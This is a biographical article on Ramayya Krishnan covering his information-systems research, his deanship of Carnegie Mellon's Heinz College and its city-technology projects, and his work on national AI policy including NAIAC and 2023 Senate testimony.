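# Ramayya Krishnan: a career in information systems, university leadership and AI policy

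## Education and research in information systems

Ramayya Krishnan is a professor of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he has taught since 1988. As of October 2026, he was also research director of the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), according to the university's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*. The university runs the center with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Krishnan was dean of the university's Heinz College of information systems and public policy from 2009 to 2025. After three decades of work on decision software, confidential data and online markets, he has recently studied workers' moves between occupations and the failures of AI systems.

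Operations research uses mathematical models, such as optimization and simulation, to make better decisions. Suppose a company with two plants and five warehouses wants the cheapest way to ship its goods. An analyst gives each route a variable for the quantity shipped, multiplies each variable by the route's freight rate and adds up the results to get the total cost. The analyst then adds limits so that no plant ships more than it makes and every warehouse receives what its customers ordered. If the cost and the limits are all linear, so that doubling a shipment doubles its effect, the model is a linear program, and a computer can find the cheapest plan even with thousands of routes.

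Management science is operations research applied to running organizations, and people often use the two names together. Information systems is the academic study of how organizations, markets and people use computing and data. A researcher in that field might study whether managers at a shipping company use an operations research model, or how the company's prices change when it starts selling on the web.

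Krishnan earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. He then earned a master's in industrial engineering and operations research and a doctorate in management science and information systems at the University of Texas at Austin. All three degrees are listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Ramayya Krishnan*. The only dates for them, 1981, 1983 and 1987, come from a commercial staff directory, The Org's *Ramayya Krishnan*, but they are consistent with the date of his first faculty post.

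Krishnan became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in 1988. He became an associate professor in 1994 and a full professor in 1997, and has held the W. W. Cooper and Ruth F. Cooper professorship since 1999, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Ramayya Krishnan*.

### Software for building and sharing decision models

By the 1980s computers could solve large linear programs, but people with training still had to write them. Krishnan's first papers were about automating part of this work. In *PM*, Krishnan (1988) described a language in which a planner states the facts of a production, distribution or inventory problem and software writes the equations. He based the language on formal logic because it has a precise meaning and lets a program draw inferences from the planner's statements.

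Krishnan (1989) explained the procedure. The planner's statements make up a logic model of the problem. The software first infers further details from it, and then a set of logic programs assembles the linear program. To take an invented case, a planner might state that a plant makes paint, that a warehouse stores it from month to month and that shops draw on the warehouse. A rule about storage is then enough to produce the equation

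opening stock + deliveries = shipments + closing stock

and the software can write it for every warehouse and every month. An analyst would do the same by hand, more slowly and with more chances to drop a term. A thirty-page article on the language followed, Krishnan's *A logic modeling language for automated model construction* (1990).

Writing statements in formal logic also takes skill, which few warehouse managers have. A second tool, PDM, therefore built the problem description through an interactive session with the user. Krishnan (1991) described PDM as using knowledge of production and distribution to guide the session and needing only a small set of basic modeling rules to construct the model. It produced the linear program in algebraic form, meaning the equations without specific data such as the current year's freight rates.

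PM and PDM were both limited to linear models of one family of problems, which probably explains why so few rules were enough. A hospital roster or an investment portfolio would have needed other rules, and success with warehouses is weak evidence that a general model builder would have worked.

His next project addressed why organizations made little use of decision software of any kind. He worked on it with Hemant Bhargava of the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey and Rudolf Müller of Humboldt University in Berlin, where Krishnan was a visiting scientist in 1995 and 1996. *Decision support on demand* (Bhargava, Krishnan and Müller, 1997) attributed the low use partly to how sellers distributed the software. A potential user had to recognize that confused deliveries were a distribution-planning problem with a known method of solution, then find a vendor, have the right kind of computer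 and convert the data into the right format. Vendors had to maintain a version for each type of machine and advertise to a small, scattered market.

The team's answer was DecisionNet, a website where people could use decision models that ran on other people's computers. A provider registered a model by describing its purpose, its location and how to call it up, and a software agent turned this into a catalog entry and, if the provider wanted one, a web form. A customer searched the catalog by keyword or category, chose a model and typed the data into the form. DecisionNet passed the data to the provider's computer, which did the calculation, and the answer went back to the customer's browser. The central server held only the information it needed to match customers with providers. Bhargava and his coauthors thought DecisionNet differed from other electronic markets of the time because its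 agents did the accounting and billing for the whole market, so providers did not each have to program these functions.

*Coming Soon to Your Favorite Library* (Bhargava and Norris, 1996) illustrates the idea with a fictional manager whose company has bought a manufacturer with ruinous shipping costs for hazardous materials. She finds four providers. The first provider's model can't easily include each state's transport taxes. The second provider's model can, and its plan beats the head office's cost target by 22 percent. This figure is part of the fictional example, not a measured result from DecisionNet.

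Andrew King, a navy lieutenant, built much of the early software for his master's thesis. In *DecisionNet*, King (1995) named Krishnan as one of the four members of the initial team and compared the scheme to renting a car instead of buying one. The software industry later sold many programs on this principle, under the name software as a service. King acknowledged that he and his colleagues had assumed providers and customers would come if they built the service. In June 1996 a free prototype was online, but the expert system meant to diagnose a customer's problem was still in development. The project showed that the arrangement could run, but a free prototype could not show whether companies would send their figures to a stranger's computer and pay for the service.

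### The confidentiality of published statistics

Krishnan also worked on how hospital systems, school authorities and statistical agencies can publish tables for researchers and planners while keeping some of the detail secret. Leaving out the secret figures may not be enough, because a reader can sometimes work them out from the totals.

Take 20 patients, of whom 12 are women and 15 have a certain condition. The clinic publishes those totals and withholds the number of women with the condition. Call that number x, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

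| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | x | 12 − x | 12 |
| Men | 15 − x | x − 7 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

No cell can hold fewer than zero people, so the top right cell keeps x at 12 or below, and the cell for men without the condition keeps it at 7 or above. In general, the hidden cell is at most the smaller of its row and column totals, and at least the row total plus the column total minus the grand total (or zero, if that is negative). Anyone who reads the totals knows that at least 7 of the 12 women have the condition. If 19 of the 20 patients had it, x could only be 11 or 12.

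The danger grows when the clinic publishes a second breakdown, this time by site. If the 20 patients come from two sites, the first might have 10 patients, all women, of whom 6 have the condition. At the second, 2 of the 10 patients are women and 9 patients have the condition, so 1 or 2 women there have it. In total, 7 or 8 women have the condition. The overall totals are the same as before, but the harmless-looking split by site has reduced the possible values from six to two.

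Dutta Chowdhury, Duncan and colleagues (1999), in *Disclosure Detection in Multivariate Categorical Databases*, gave database managers a way to check before a release whether the published totals would reveal a hidden cell. Krishnan was the third of the five authors. The manager can use two linear programs, constrained by the published totals, to find the largest and smallest values the cell could have. If the two are close together, the release reveals the cell's approximate value.

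Solving two linear programs for every cell of a large database is slow. When each published table crosses two attributes, however, the problem has the same structure as a shipping problem, with people in place of goods. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues used that structure to design two fast algorithms. They expressed these as two table operations, cell-maxima and cell-minima, that are easy to program. They also extended the approach to tables that the publisher has deliberately blurred before release.

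The check covers only what a reader can deduce from the published tables. A nurse who already knows the diagnoses of three patients can subtract them and get a narrower range than the audit reports. The publisher also has to decide how narrow a range is too narrow and how much useful detail to give up to widen it.

### Behavior in digital markets

From the late 1990s, internet commerce gave researchers records of prices, downloads and calls on a scale that surveys could not match. NITRD's federal biography, *Ramayya Krishnan*, describes his interest in consumer and social behavior in "digitally instrumented environments", meaning settings where software logs what people do. Three studies he did with colleagues show how he used such records.

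The earliest study, *Prices and Price Dispersion on the Web* (Clay, Krishnan and Wolff, 2001), tracked the prices of 399 books at 32 online stores between August 1999 and January 2000. The sample combined *New York Times* bestsellers, computer bestsellers and randomly chosen books. Neither the level of prices nor the spread between stores changed over those months, although economists had expected the web to lower prices and bring them closer together because shoppers could compare stores in minutes.

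Price differences between books partly fit the theory. Clay and colleagues found that prices were lower and closer together where there was more competition, and that widely advertised books cost less when competition was held constant. Bestsellers sold at the lowest fraction of the publisher's suggested price and randomly chosen titles at the highest. The three economists suggested that prices failed to converge because stores had differentiated themselves, even though they sold identical books.

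Six months is a short period, though, and prices may have fallen before August 1999, when the first online stores had already been open for some years, or they may have fallen later. Because every store in the sample was online, the comparison over time also provides little evidence about how online prices differed from those in ordinary bookshops.

The second study was about music sharing. Napster, launched in May 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers, and volunteers soon built smaller networks, known as OpenNap, on the same design. Many people thought such networks would get better without limit as they grew. Asvanund, Clay, Krishnan and Michael Smith (2002) tested this on the six most popular OpenNap networks in *An Empirical Analysis of Network Externalities in Peer-to-Peer Music-Sharing Networks*. A journal version came out in 2004.

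They wrote a program that behaved like an ordinary user. Every 18 hours from December 2000 to April 2001, it logged in, searched for 170 songs by popular artists in 17 genres, and recorded how many copies it found and how long it had to wait. The networks had between 68 and 8,618 users, with an average of 3,118.

A new user brings songs but also takes up capacity on the server and on other users' connections. The model therefore treats a network's value as the benefit of its content minus the harm from congestion. If each new user adds less content and more delay than the one before, then beyond some size, another user makes the network worse for everyone already on it.

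The part of the argument about content held up well. In networks of about average size, a thousand extra users were associated with about three more copies of a typical song; at twice that size, the estimates imply less than half that gain. Copies per user fell as networks grew, as economists would expect if people in larger groups are more likely to take without giving. This is a little surprising because Napster shared every downloaded song automatically unless the user switched sharing off. But the four researchers could not rule out that larger networks simply attracted people with different tastes.

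Congestion also rose. With the number of servers held fixed, an increase of a thousand users was associated with searches that took about 60 percent longer. It is less certain that congestion rises at an increasing rate, as the argument requires. For searches and download attempts, the 2002 version fits curves in which delay grows exponentially if it grows at all, so the data could show that delay increases with size but could not really test whether the increase accelerates. The study also relied on assumptions to convert the copies and waiting times it measured into benefit for users. It supports the claim in the 2004 abstract of *An Empirical Analysis of Network Externalities in Peer-to-Peer Music-Sharing Networks* that the best size for these networks is bounded, but it does not estimate that size. Asvanund and colleagues limited the result to networks with a central catalog, which excluded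 designs such as Gnutella and Kazaa.

The third study examined why friends buy the same things. They may have similar tastes, which sociologists call homophily, or one may influence the other. A seller needs to know which, because offering discounts to a customer's friends makes sense if their tastes are similar, while rewarding the customer for spreading the word is better if one friend influences another. The two explanations look almost identical in a single snapshot of purchases.

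*Homophily or Influence?* (Ma, Montgomery and Krishnan, 2009) uses purchases of ring-back tones to help separate homophily from influence. In India, phone customers can buy these tones, which are songs that callers hear while they wait for an answer. A customer who calls a friend with a tone hears that friend's choice, so call records show when each exposure happened. An Indian phone company supplied six months of call records for more than 3.7 million customers in one city, of whom over 740,000 bought tones. The researchers found 2,243 groups of four people who all had regular phone contact with one another, and drew 300 of these groups at random.

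To separate influence from homophily, they assumed that a person's tastes stay the same over six months, while exposure to friends' songs changes from week to week. If purchases follow the changes in exposure, influence is the more likely cause. If members of a group resemble one another regardless of what they have just heard, the similarity reflects homophily. The statistical model splits each decision into when to buy and which category of song to buy, and estimates the effects of influence and homophily on each.

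The 2009 draft found evidence of both friends' influence and similarity within groups in the choice of song. The influence estimate was 0.144, with a 95 percent range from 0.077 to 0.221. In this type of model, that means one more unit of exposure to a category raises the odds of choosing it over another by about 15 percent. For timing, the influence estimate was −0.014 and its range included zero, so there was no evidence that friends affected when people bought, though similarity within groups appeared there too.

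Ma, Krishnan and Montgomery (2015) came to a different conclusion about timing in the published paper, *Latent Homophily or Social Influence?*. Their analysis, which also allowed for outside factors common to everyone, found strong influence on timing as well as on choice. The effect on choice deserves more confidence because it appears in both versions, while the effect on timing evidently depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. Both versions assume that tastes are stable. If a new film made the same song attractive to four friends in the same week, and the allowance for outside factors missed it, the model would count their shared enthusiasm as influence. Groups of four who all phone each other are also unusually close, so influence may be weaker among looser acquaintances.

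Krishnan studied ring-back tones again with Bin Zhang of the University of Arizona and Paul Pavlou of Temple University, using data on 200 million calls from 1.4 million users. They split the data into separate friendship networks of 200 or 500 people to make the computation feasible, and found that indirect peers had a significant positive effect on adoption in the larger networks (Temple University, 2019). A later paper, *The ripple effect of social influence in phone communication network*, notes that both ring-back studies measured exposure to the tones people heard but did not directly analyze the influence that passes through the calls themselves.

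## Dean of Heinz College, 2008 to 2025

Krishnan was a founding faculty member of Carnegie Mellon's master's program in information systems management. The university also credits him with a large part in creating iLab, a research center he later directed. His school, the Heinz School of Public Policy and Management, was therefore already teaching information technology when it became Heinz College in 2008.

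The college combines a School of Public Policy and Management with a School of Information Systems and Management, and the two share one faculty. The idea is that many public problems require knowledge of both fields. For example, a city that wants its traffic lights to respond to traffic needs software, money for cameras, and officials who will let researchers change the signals. Krishnan said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Krishnan Named Heinz College Dean* that the shared faculty "creates new opportunities to innovate on complex problems" where policy, technology and management meet.

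Krishnan became interim dean in August 2008 and dean on 1 July 2009. The university gave him a second five-year term in July 2014 and a third term, announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *News Briefs* (2020), in July 2020. In May 2024 the provost, James Garrett, announced that Krishnan would step down at the end of the next academic year. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics from the University of Notre Dame, succeeded him on 1 July 2025.

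Some biographies give 2008 as the year he became dean, probably because they count the interim year or date his deanship from the founding of the college. The encyclopedia article *Heinz College* dates the official launch to 24 October 2008, after a grant from the Heinz foundations, and already calls him dean at that event. The university's statement that he led the college for "more than 16 years" also includes the interim period, since he was full dean for exactly 16.

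Most of the praise for Krishnan's work as dean comes from his employer. When the university reappointed him in 2014, its interim provost, Nathan Urban, credited the college with better fundraising, faculty hiring and student quality, and called Krishnan's leadership essential. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ramayya Krishnan Reappointed Dean of Carnegie Mellon's H. John Heinz III College* (2014) gives no figures for these improvements. According to a biography on the World Economic Forum's website, he founded four research centers that raised close to $100 million in about a decade, but the biography does not break down the total.

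The centers' projects are easier to judge because newspapers and government agencies also reported on some of them. Researchers from other parts of the university often led these projects, so a good result is only indirect evidence about Krishnan, whose college housed the centers.

### Traffic lights, fires and police patrols

Traffic21 grew out of a suggestion by Henry Hillman, a Pittsburgh businessman and philanthropist who disliked waiting at red lights when nobody was crossing. In 2009 he suggested to the university's president that Pittsburgh could serve as a test bed for transportation technology, according to *Surtrac Allows Traffic To Move at the Speed of Technology* (Opdyke, 2019). His foundation supplied the seed money, and other Pittsburgh foundations added to it. Traffic21's web page gives 2010 as the founding year, but Carnegie Mellon University (2012) and *Grant Funds Transportation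 Research Center at Carnegie Mellon*, in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2012), both date the launch to 2009.

The institute, which Heinz College directed, first funded a dozen pilot projects, including an app that showed which downtown garages had free spaces and another that estimated when the next bus would arrive. The best-documented pilot is Surtrac, a system of traffic signals designed by Stephen Smith's group at the university's Robotics Institute. Each signal sets its own timing without a central computer. It detects approaching vehicles, calculates the most efficient timing to move them through the intersection, and sends its plan to neighboring signals so that they can allow for the traffic it is about to release.

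Surtrac started at nine intersections in the East Liberty neighborhood in 2012. Testers drove the 12 busiest routes in March, under the old timings, and again in June with Surtrac running. Average travel time fell by 26 percent and waiting time by 41 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*. Travel times improved most at midday, by 33 percent, and least in the evening, by 18 percent. Some routes, mostly those the old rush-hour timings had favored, got slower at certain times of day.

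Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, so lighter traffic can't explain the improvement. But the test had no comparison group of ordinary intersections, so another change between March and June could explain part of it. By 2019 Surtrac controlled 50 intersections, about 15 percent of Pittsburgh's total, and Smith's company had installed it in four other cities.

Traffic21 also helped the university win federal money. In 2012 the Department of Transportation gave Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania $3.5 million for a joint research center on safe and efficient transportation. KDKA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Announces $8 Million Grant At Special Traffic21 Conference* reported another $8.4 million for work on safety in road construction zones.

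Metro21 extended the same approach to other city services. It began as a university initiative in 2014 and became the Metro21: Smart Cities Institute in March 2018. According to a Carnegie Mellon University leaflet, it has had more than 50 projects in the Pittsburgh area and over $10 million in partner funding.

In one of them, students led by doctoral student Michael Madaio built a model to help the fire department choose which buildings to inspect. They trained it on past fire incidents, inspections, business permits and property conditions, then used it to score the city's roughly 22,000 commercial buildings. It put 57 in the highest-risk group. Barsotti (2018), in *CMU Model Is Nation's Best Fire Predictor*, called the prediction extremely accurate because 50 of the 57 had a "fire incident of some type" within a year.

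Bauder reported in *50 of 57 buildings rated 'high risk' for fire in Pittsburgh* that most of the 50 calls were for smoke alarms, short circuits and cooking fires, and only six were actual fires in the building. Six fires among 57 buildings may still be far above the normal rate, in which case inspectors should go there first. But neither account gives the rate for other buildings, and a model trained on past incidents may partly be identifying places where the alarm often goes off.

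A more contentious project predicted where violent crime was likely, so that police could patrol those places. The model used reported crimes and emergency calls, but no data on individuals, race or income. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* reports that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and by 24 percent in chronic ones, with four arrests in 20,000 patrols and no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. Even without data on race, such a model could still be unfair, because people in some neighborhoods call the police more readily than in others. The project ended in December 2019, and Metro21 held a listening session about it in June 2020.

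### The Living Analytics Research Centre

The Living Analytics Research Centre was closer to Krishnan's own research on digital markets. Carnegie Mellon and Singapore Management University set it up in March 2011 to study consumer and social behavior using people's data from phones, social media and other networks. Singapore's National Research Foundation gave S$26 million over five years, which KDnuggets (2011) reported as US$20 million. Singapore Management University (2011) put the center's total size at S$60 million, including contributions from the two universities and others.

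The center had bases in Singapore and at iLab in Pittsburgh, which Krishnan then directed. Forty doctoral students from Singapore were each to spend a year in Pittsburgh. Researchers would also study how people weigh privacy against the benefits of sharing information, a question related to Krishnan's earlier work on confidential tables.

In 2017 the foundation granted another $25 million to fund the center until 2021. By then Mark Kamlet, a former Carnegie Mellon provost, was the university's director of the center. One project would use data on jobs and skills to build a network of how they were related, so that software could recommend jobs and career plans to workers whose occupations were changing. Another would help people keep track of what they ate. Singapore Management University (2017) describes both projects as plans, so it isn't evidence of whether either helped anyone.

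### The Block Center and changing occupations

Krishnan later pursued the same question about jobs and skills at the Block Center for Technology and Society. Keith Block, a university trustee and senior executive at the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, gave the lead gift of $15 million, which the university announced in February 2018. The center opened in 2019 with Krishnan as founding faculty director. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018), its first subject was the future of work. It later added an initiative on responsible AI.

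Krishnan and Christophe Combemale lead the center's research on how workers change occupations. A company planning a battery factory, for example, needs to know whether the region has enough suitable workers or could train them in time. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Workforce Supply Chains Initiative* describes a set of tools for answering this question for different industries and places.

The researchers start with the occupation the employer needs. They look for other occupations that require similar skills, count the people in the region who work in them, and compare their wages with what the new job would pay. They also estimate how many of these people change occupation in a typical year. To measure similarity, Nikhil George, Combemale, Krishnan and Rahul Telang used the skills listed in job advertisements together with a language model, which helps because two employers may describe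 the same skill in different words.

Combemale estimated for Carnegie Mellon University that the Pittsburgh area may have over 46,000 workers whose skills are close to an electrician's. But fewer than 3,000 of them change occupation in any year, and a single occupation tends to attract less than 10 percent of those who do. On these figures, Pittsburgh could expect fewer than 300 new electricians a year from this group.

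With more training, the pool would grow to over 130,000 workers, of whom more than 8,000 change occupation each year. If the 10 percent limit still held, the yearly supply would rise to roughly 800. So a company that looked only at skills would badly overestimate how fast it could hire. The estimates also depend on future workers changing occupations about as often as past ones did, although a large pay rise might persuade more of them to switch. Even workers with similar skills would often need a license to do electrical work.

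Two related studies applied this kind of analysis to national policy and AI. Elizaveta Gonchar, Combemale and Krishnan proposed a way to check whether regions have the skills for the semiconductor plants that the US CHIPS and Science Act encourages through subsidies. Laurence Ales, Combemale and Krishnan examined which combinations of tasks make generative AI easier or harder to adopt, and where workers might look for jobs if it displaced them.

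Krishnan also stepped down as the Block Center's faculty director in July 2025, the month Martin took over the college. Martin became the center's interim faculty director. Carnegie Mellon University said Krishnan planned to continue working on many of the center's initiatives.

### Advice to governments and Pennsylvania's reopening

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Krishnan led a Carnegie Mellon team that advised Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, on when to lift restrictions. In April 2020, about 30 faculty members, students and other researchers worked on a data dashboard, as Simonton (2020) reported in *Wolf administration to use Carnegie Mellon-developed data dashboard in reopening Pennsylvania*. Five state departments, including those for health, labor and revenue, supplied the data.

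For each county, the tool used data on reported cases per head, hospital and intensive-care beds, population density and the number of residents over 60. It also included the number of people who worked in closed industries, since reopening would bring them back into contact with one another. The law firm Duane Morris lists these factors in *Pennsylvania's Data-Driven COVID-19 Reopening Plan Begins with Counties in Yellow Phase* (2020). Officials could use the tool to compare scenarios, such as the likely effects on health and employment of reopening one industry before another.

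The state had separate requirements for testing, contact tracing and the rate of infection, which had to average fewer than 50 cases per 100,000 people over 14 days. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dashboard Will Help Inform State Decision-Makers During Pandemic*, Krishnan cautioned that a county might meet every indicator in the tool and still be unfit to open because, for example, its workers lacked protective supplies. Wolf also told reporters that the criteria were "not a hard and fast rule", according to Guza (2020) in *Gov. Wolf*.

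On 8 May, 24 counties in the northwest and north-central parts of the state moved to a less restrictive phase. How much the dashboard influenced that choice is unclear. Wolf had named those two regions and that date on 22 April, while Carnegie Mellon was still developing and evaluating the tool. The counties were also mostly thinly populated and had few cases, so officials might well have picked them without it.

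A dashboard could not fix the gaps in other parts of the plan. Couloumbis and Fernandez (2020), in *Pa. will ease coronavirus restrictions in 24 northwest, north-central counties*, reported that the state aimed to test 2 percent of the population each month, far below what most national experts recommended. The state had not said how many contact tracers it would hire, and 131 public health nurses were tracing contacts for about 60 percent of the state.

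Before the pandemic, Krishnan had advised Pennsylvania on information technology and services as a member of a board that Wolf chaired. He also served on the policy advisory board of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and advised the president of the Asian Development Bank on technology and economic development.

### Honors

His government work was part of the reason for his election to the National Academy of Public Administration, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Heinz College Dean Krishnan Named National Academy of Public Administration Fellow*. Other bodies honored his research or his leadership in the field:

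| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | INFORMS Fellow | INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research and management science | Leadership and innovation in linking those fields with information systems |
| 2015 | Nayudamma Award | Nayudamma Centre for Development Alternatives | Contributions to sustainable development |
| 2018 | Bright Internet Award | Korea Society of Management Information Systems | Scholarly achievements in management information systems |
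| 2019 | Academy Fellow | National Academy of Public Administration | Partnerships between government, business and universities, and service on the state and federal advisory boards |

The Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, named Krishnan a Distinguished Alumnus in 2017, and the University of Texas at Austin named him an Outstanding Alumnus in 2020. He is also a Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in its section for information, computing and communication.

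## INFORMS president and federal AI adviser

Krishnan's route into national AI policy began at INFORMS, the operations research society. He had already led its computing and information systems groups when members elected him its 25th president in October 2017. He became president-elect in January 2018 and began a one-year term as president in January 2019. INFORMS (2017) reported 12,500 members from nearly 90 countries.

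### The case for operations research in AI

As president, Krishnan worried that outsiders gave operations research little credit for AI. In *Time to engage in a world full of challenging problems* (2019), his first column for the society's magazine, OR/MS Today, he wrote that business leaders would attribute Uber's success to computer science or AI. He added that they seldom mentioned operations research and that some did not know what it was. Yet Uber has to decide which driver to send to which passenger, a problem closely related to the shipping problems that operations researchers have studied for decades.

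He set out his main argument in *Ensuring INFORMS' place in fast-moving AI race* (OR/MS Today, 2019). He wrote that AI has three layers (sensing, learning and decision-making) and that operations research contributes to all of them. For instance, a parcel company's software might record where the vans are, learn from past trips how long each street takes, and then choose the day's routes, which is a traditional operations research problem.

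Training a machine learning model is itself an optimization problem, because it means adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its errors are as small as possible. A common method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which adjustments would reduce the errors on that batch, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. In *Advances in Integrating AI & O.R.*, Krishnan and Van Hentenryck trace this method to the operations research community and say that machine learning researchers then refined and expanded it. They also expected AI to help operations researchers build a new generation of optimization software.

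AI and operations research share mathematics, but an AI company can use an algorithm from operations research without hiring anyone from the field. That may be why Krishnan put so much effort into publicity and partnerships. In March 2019 he appointed an AI strategy committee of Pascal Van Hentenryck, Radhika Kulkarni, Phebe Vayanos and Madeleine Udell. He asked them to work out where the two fields overlapped, interest INFORMS members in AI, tell outsiders what operations research contributed, and find a place for operations research in new data science and AI degrees.

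The committee planned two white papers, according to OR/MS Today's *O.R., AI activities expand INFORMS' outreach, impact* (2019). One would give INFORMS a strategy, and the other would make the case to funding agencies, policymakers and other societies. Krishnan and Van Hentenryck presented the strategy at the annual meeting in Seattle in October. The second paper was still a plan in December, when Krishnan reviewed the year in OR/MS Today's *O.R., analytics and AI woven into fabric of INFORMS* (2019).

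In the finished paper, INFORMS asked, among other things, whether AI threatened operations research, and stressed collaboration with other disciplines, which all the societies it had approached favored. The wider strategy also called for a data science journal and more lobbying on national AI policy, according to INFORMS's *Rammayya Krishnan*. INFORMS dates both the journal's launch and a partnership with computer scientists to Krishnan's presidency, although the formal proposal for their joint workshops came in July 2020, after his term.

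Krishnan met federal officials through the lobbying. In May 2019 he spoke with Lynne Parker of the White House science office and Kamie Roberts of NIST, who were helping to lead the government's AI strategy. In August he was the only speaker at a dinner in Boston for more than a dozen senior congressional staff, where they discussed ethics, research funding and the future of work. In OR/MS Today's *The intersection of O.R. and AI* (2019), he suggested that operations researchers could help decide which workers needed retraining and how to provide it, a question he was also pursuing at the Block Center.

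The workshops with computer scientists were meant to overcome practical obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Das, Dickerson et al., 2020), which Krishnan wrote with five co-authors, lists several. The two fields often have different names for the same idea. For example, "reinforcement learning" in AI is roughly "approximate dynamic programming" in operations research. AI researchers try to build intelligent agents, while operations researchers usually try to improve an existing process. AI also attracted far more money and students.

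*Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops held between 2021 and 2024. More than 60 researchers attended the first, which was held online in September 2021. The second, in Atlanta in August 2022, was about trustworthy AI, and the third was about specific problems such as the opioid epidemic and supply chains.

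A talk at the Atlanta workshop described a project that combined the two fields. Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School had worked with Sierra Leone's medical supplies agency on sending medicines to clinics. The usual method is to forecast each clinic's demand as accurately as possible and then plan the shipments. But if the forecast is too low for a clinic that is about to run out, patients go without medicine, while the same error at a well-stocked clinic may do no harm. Bastani's method gave more weight in training to the data that mattered most for the shipping decision. It reduced unmet demand compared with a forecast that ignored the decision, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out*.

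The series led to a summer school in 2024 and to recommendations for joint funding, degrees, long-term research programs, publishing and test data. In *A Prominent Role for INFORMS in the Age of AI* (OR/MS Today, 2025), Krishnan and 13 coauthors were more anxious, warning that AI might overshadow operations research even where the older methods gave better answers, and that the field could stagnate. They wanted INFORMS to lead in combining the two. For example, a language model could let managers question an optimization model in ordinary English, which is close to what Krishnan had attempted with PDM in 1991. Operations research methods can often prove that a plan is the best possible, but their value doesn't guarantee specialists a role, because an AI system can also run optimization software.

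### The National AI Advisory Committee

In April 2022 the Block Center, which Krishnan then directed, launched a university-wide initiative on responsible AI to turn research into policy, train students and staff, and work with outside partners. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy, moderated the opening panel, which included speakers from the White House and Salesforce. According to Technical.ly, another professor, Hoda Heidari, warned at the panel that developers often ask communities for advice without first building a relationship with them.

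That month the US Department of Commerce also appointed Krishnan to the new National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress had provided for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee's task was to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office on subjects such as American competitiveness, the state of AI science and the workforce, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. It could recommend policy but could not make rules, fund programs or compel agencies to act.

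The 27 members came from universities, companies, labor groups and nonprofits. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so some members worked for companies that the committee's advice could affect. Members had three-year terms, and the secretary of commerce could reappoint them once. In *Department of Commerce's New National AI Advisory Committee Members Announced*, Hunter gave 4 May 2022 as the date of the first meeting and said that NIST would provide administrative support. Krishnan argued in WESA's *CMU dean to help launch new federal artificial intelligence initiative* that transparency and responsible use would help more industries adopt AI.

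Krishnan and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, chaired the working group on AI futures, which covered preparedness, opportunities and competitiveness. Its other members were Jack Clark of Anthropic, the philosopher David Danks, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services.

The group's own writings are harder to identify. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* lists findings on the future risks of AI, a statement on existential risk and the proceedings of a discussion about data transparency. All three would suit the group, and the last is close to Krishnan's own proposals, but NAIAC does not attribute any of them to the group. There is also no good reason to credit him personally with the full committee's recommendations, which ranged from police use of AI to emerging economies.

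NAIAC's web page from late 2024 listed his term as April 2022 to April 2025. April 2025 was therefore the scheduled end, and it is unclear whether he served until then. Four members who joined in September 2024 had terms that ran to September 2027, but available accounts do not show whether the committee was still active in 2025 and 2026.

### Proposals to the Senate in 2023

On 12 September 2023, Krishnan testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security, saying that he spoke for himself and not for NAIAC (Krishnan, 2023). He complained that leading AI companies would not disclose what data they trained their models on, or how they tried to prevent harmful answers. Companies were nevertheless considering these models for medicine, criminal justice and recruiting.

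If a federal agency wanted to buy software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, Krishnan's proposals would affect the purchase, the software and its data, the tests it had to pass and what happened when it failed.

**Risk management.** He first asked Congress to require all federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework has four functions. An agency using hiring software, for example, would make someone responsible for it (govern) and identify whom it could harm, such as applicants with a gap in their careers (map). The agency would then test how often the software wrongly rejected such people (measure) and decide whether to fix it, have a person review its rankings or stop using it (manage).

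This was the least controversial proposal. Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry group BSA and also a NAIAC member, supported federal use of the framework, including in procurement. She went further and asked Congress to require companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, praised the framework, and his organization had encouraged the government to explore using it in federal contracts. Both positions are in the Senate Commerce Committee's official hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

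Omaar (2023) was more cautious. In *Testimony on "The Need for Transparency in AI" to the Senate Subcommittee*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, she warned that the framework was "not a silver bullet" and wanted companies to explore other safeguards too. An agency could follow all four steps and still buy a poor system, because the framework does not set a maximum error rate.

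Senator Jerry Moran told the hearing that he had written an amendment to the annual defense bill that would make agencies apply the framework. Congress does not appear to have enacted such a general requirement, but in April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterward. Much of what Krishnan wanted from the framework therefore became federal policy.

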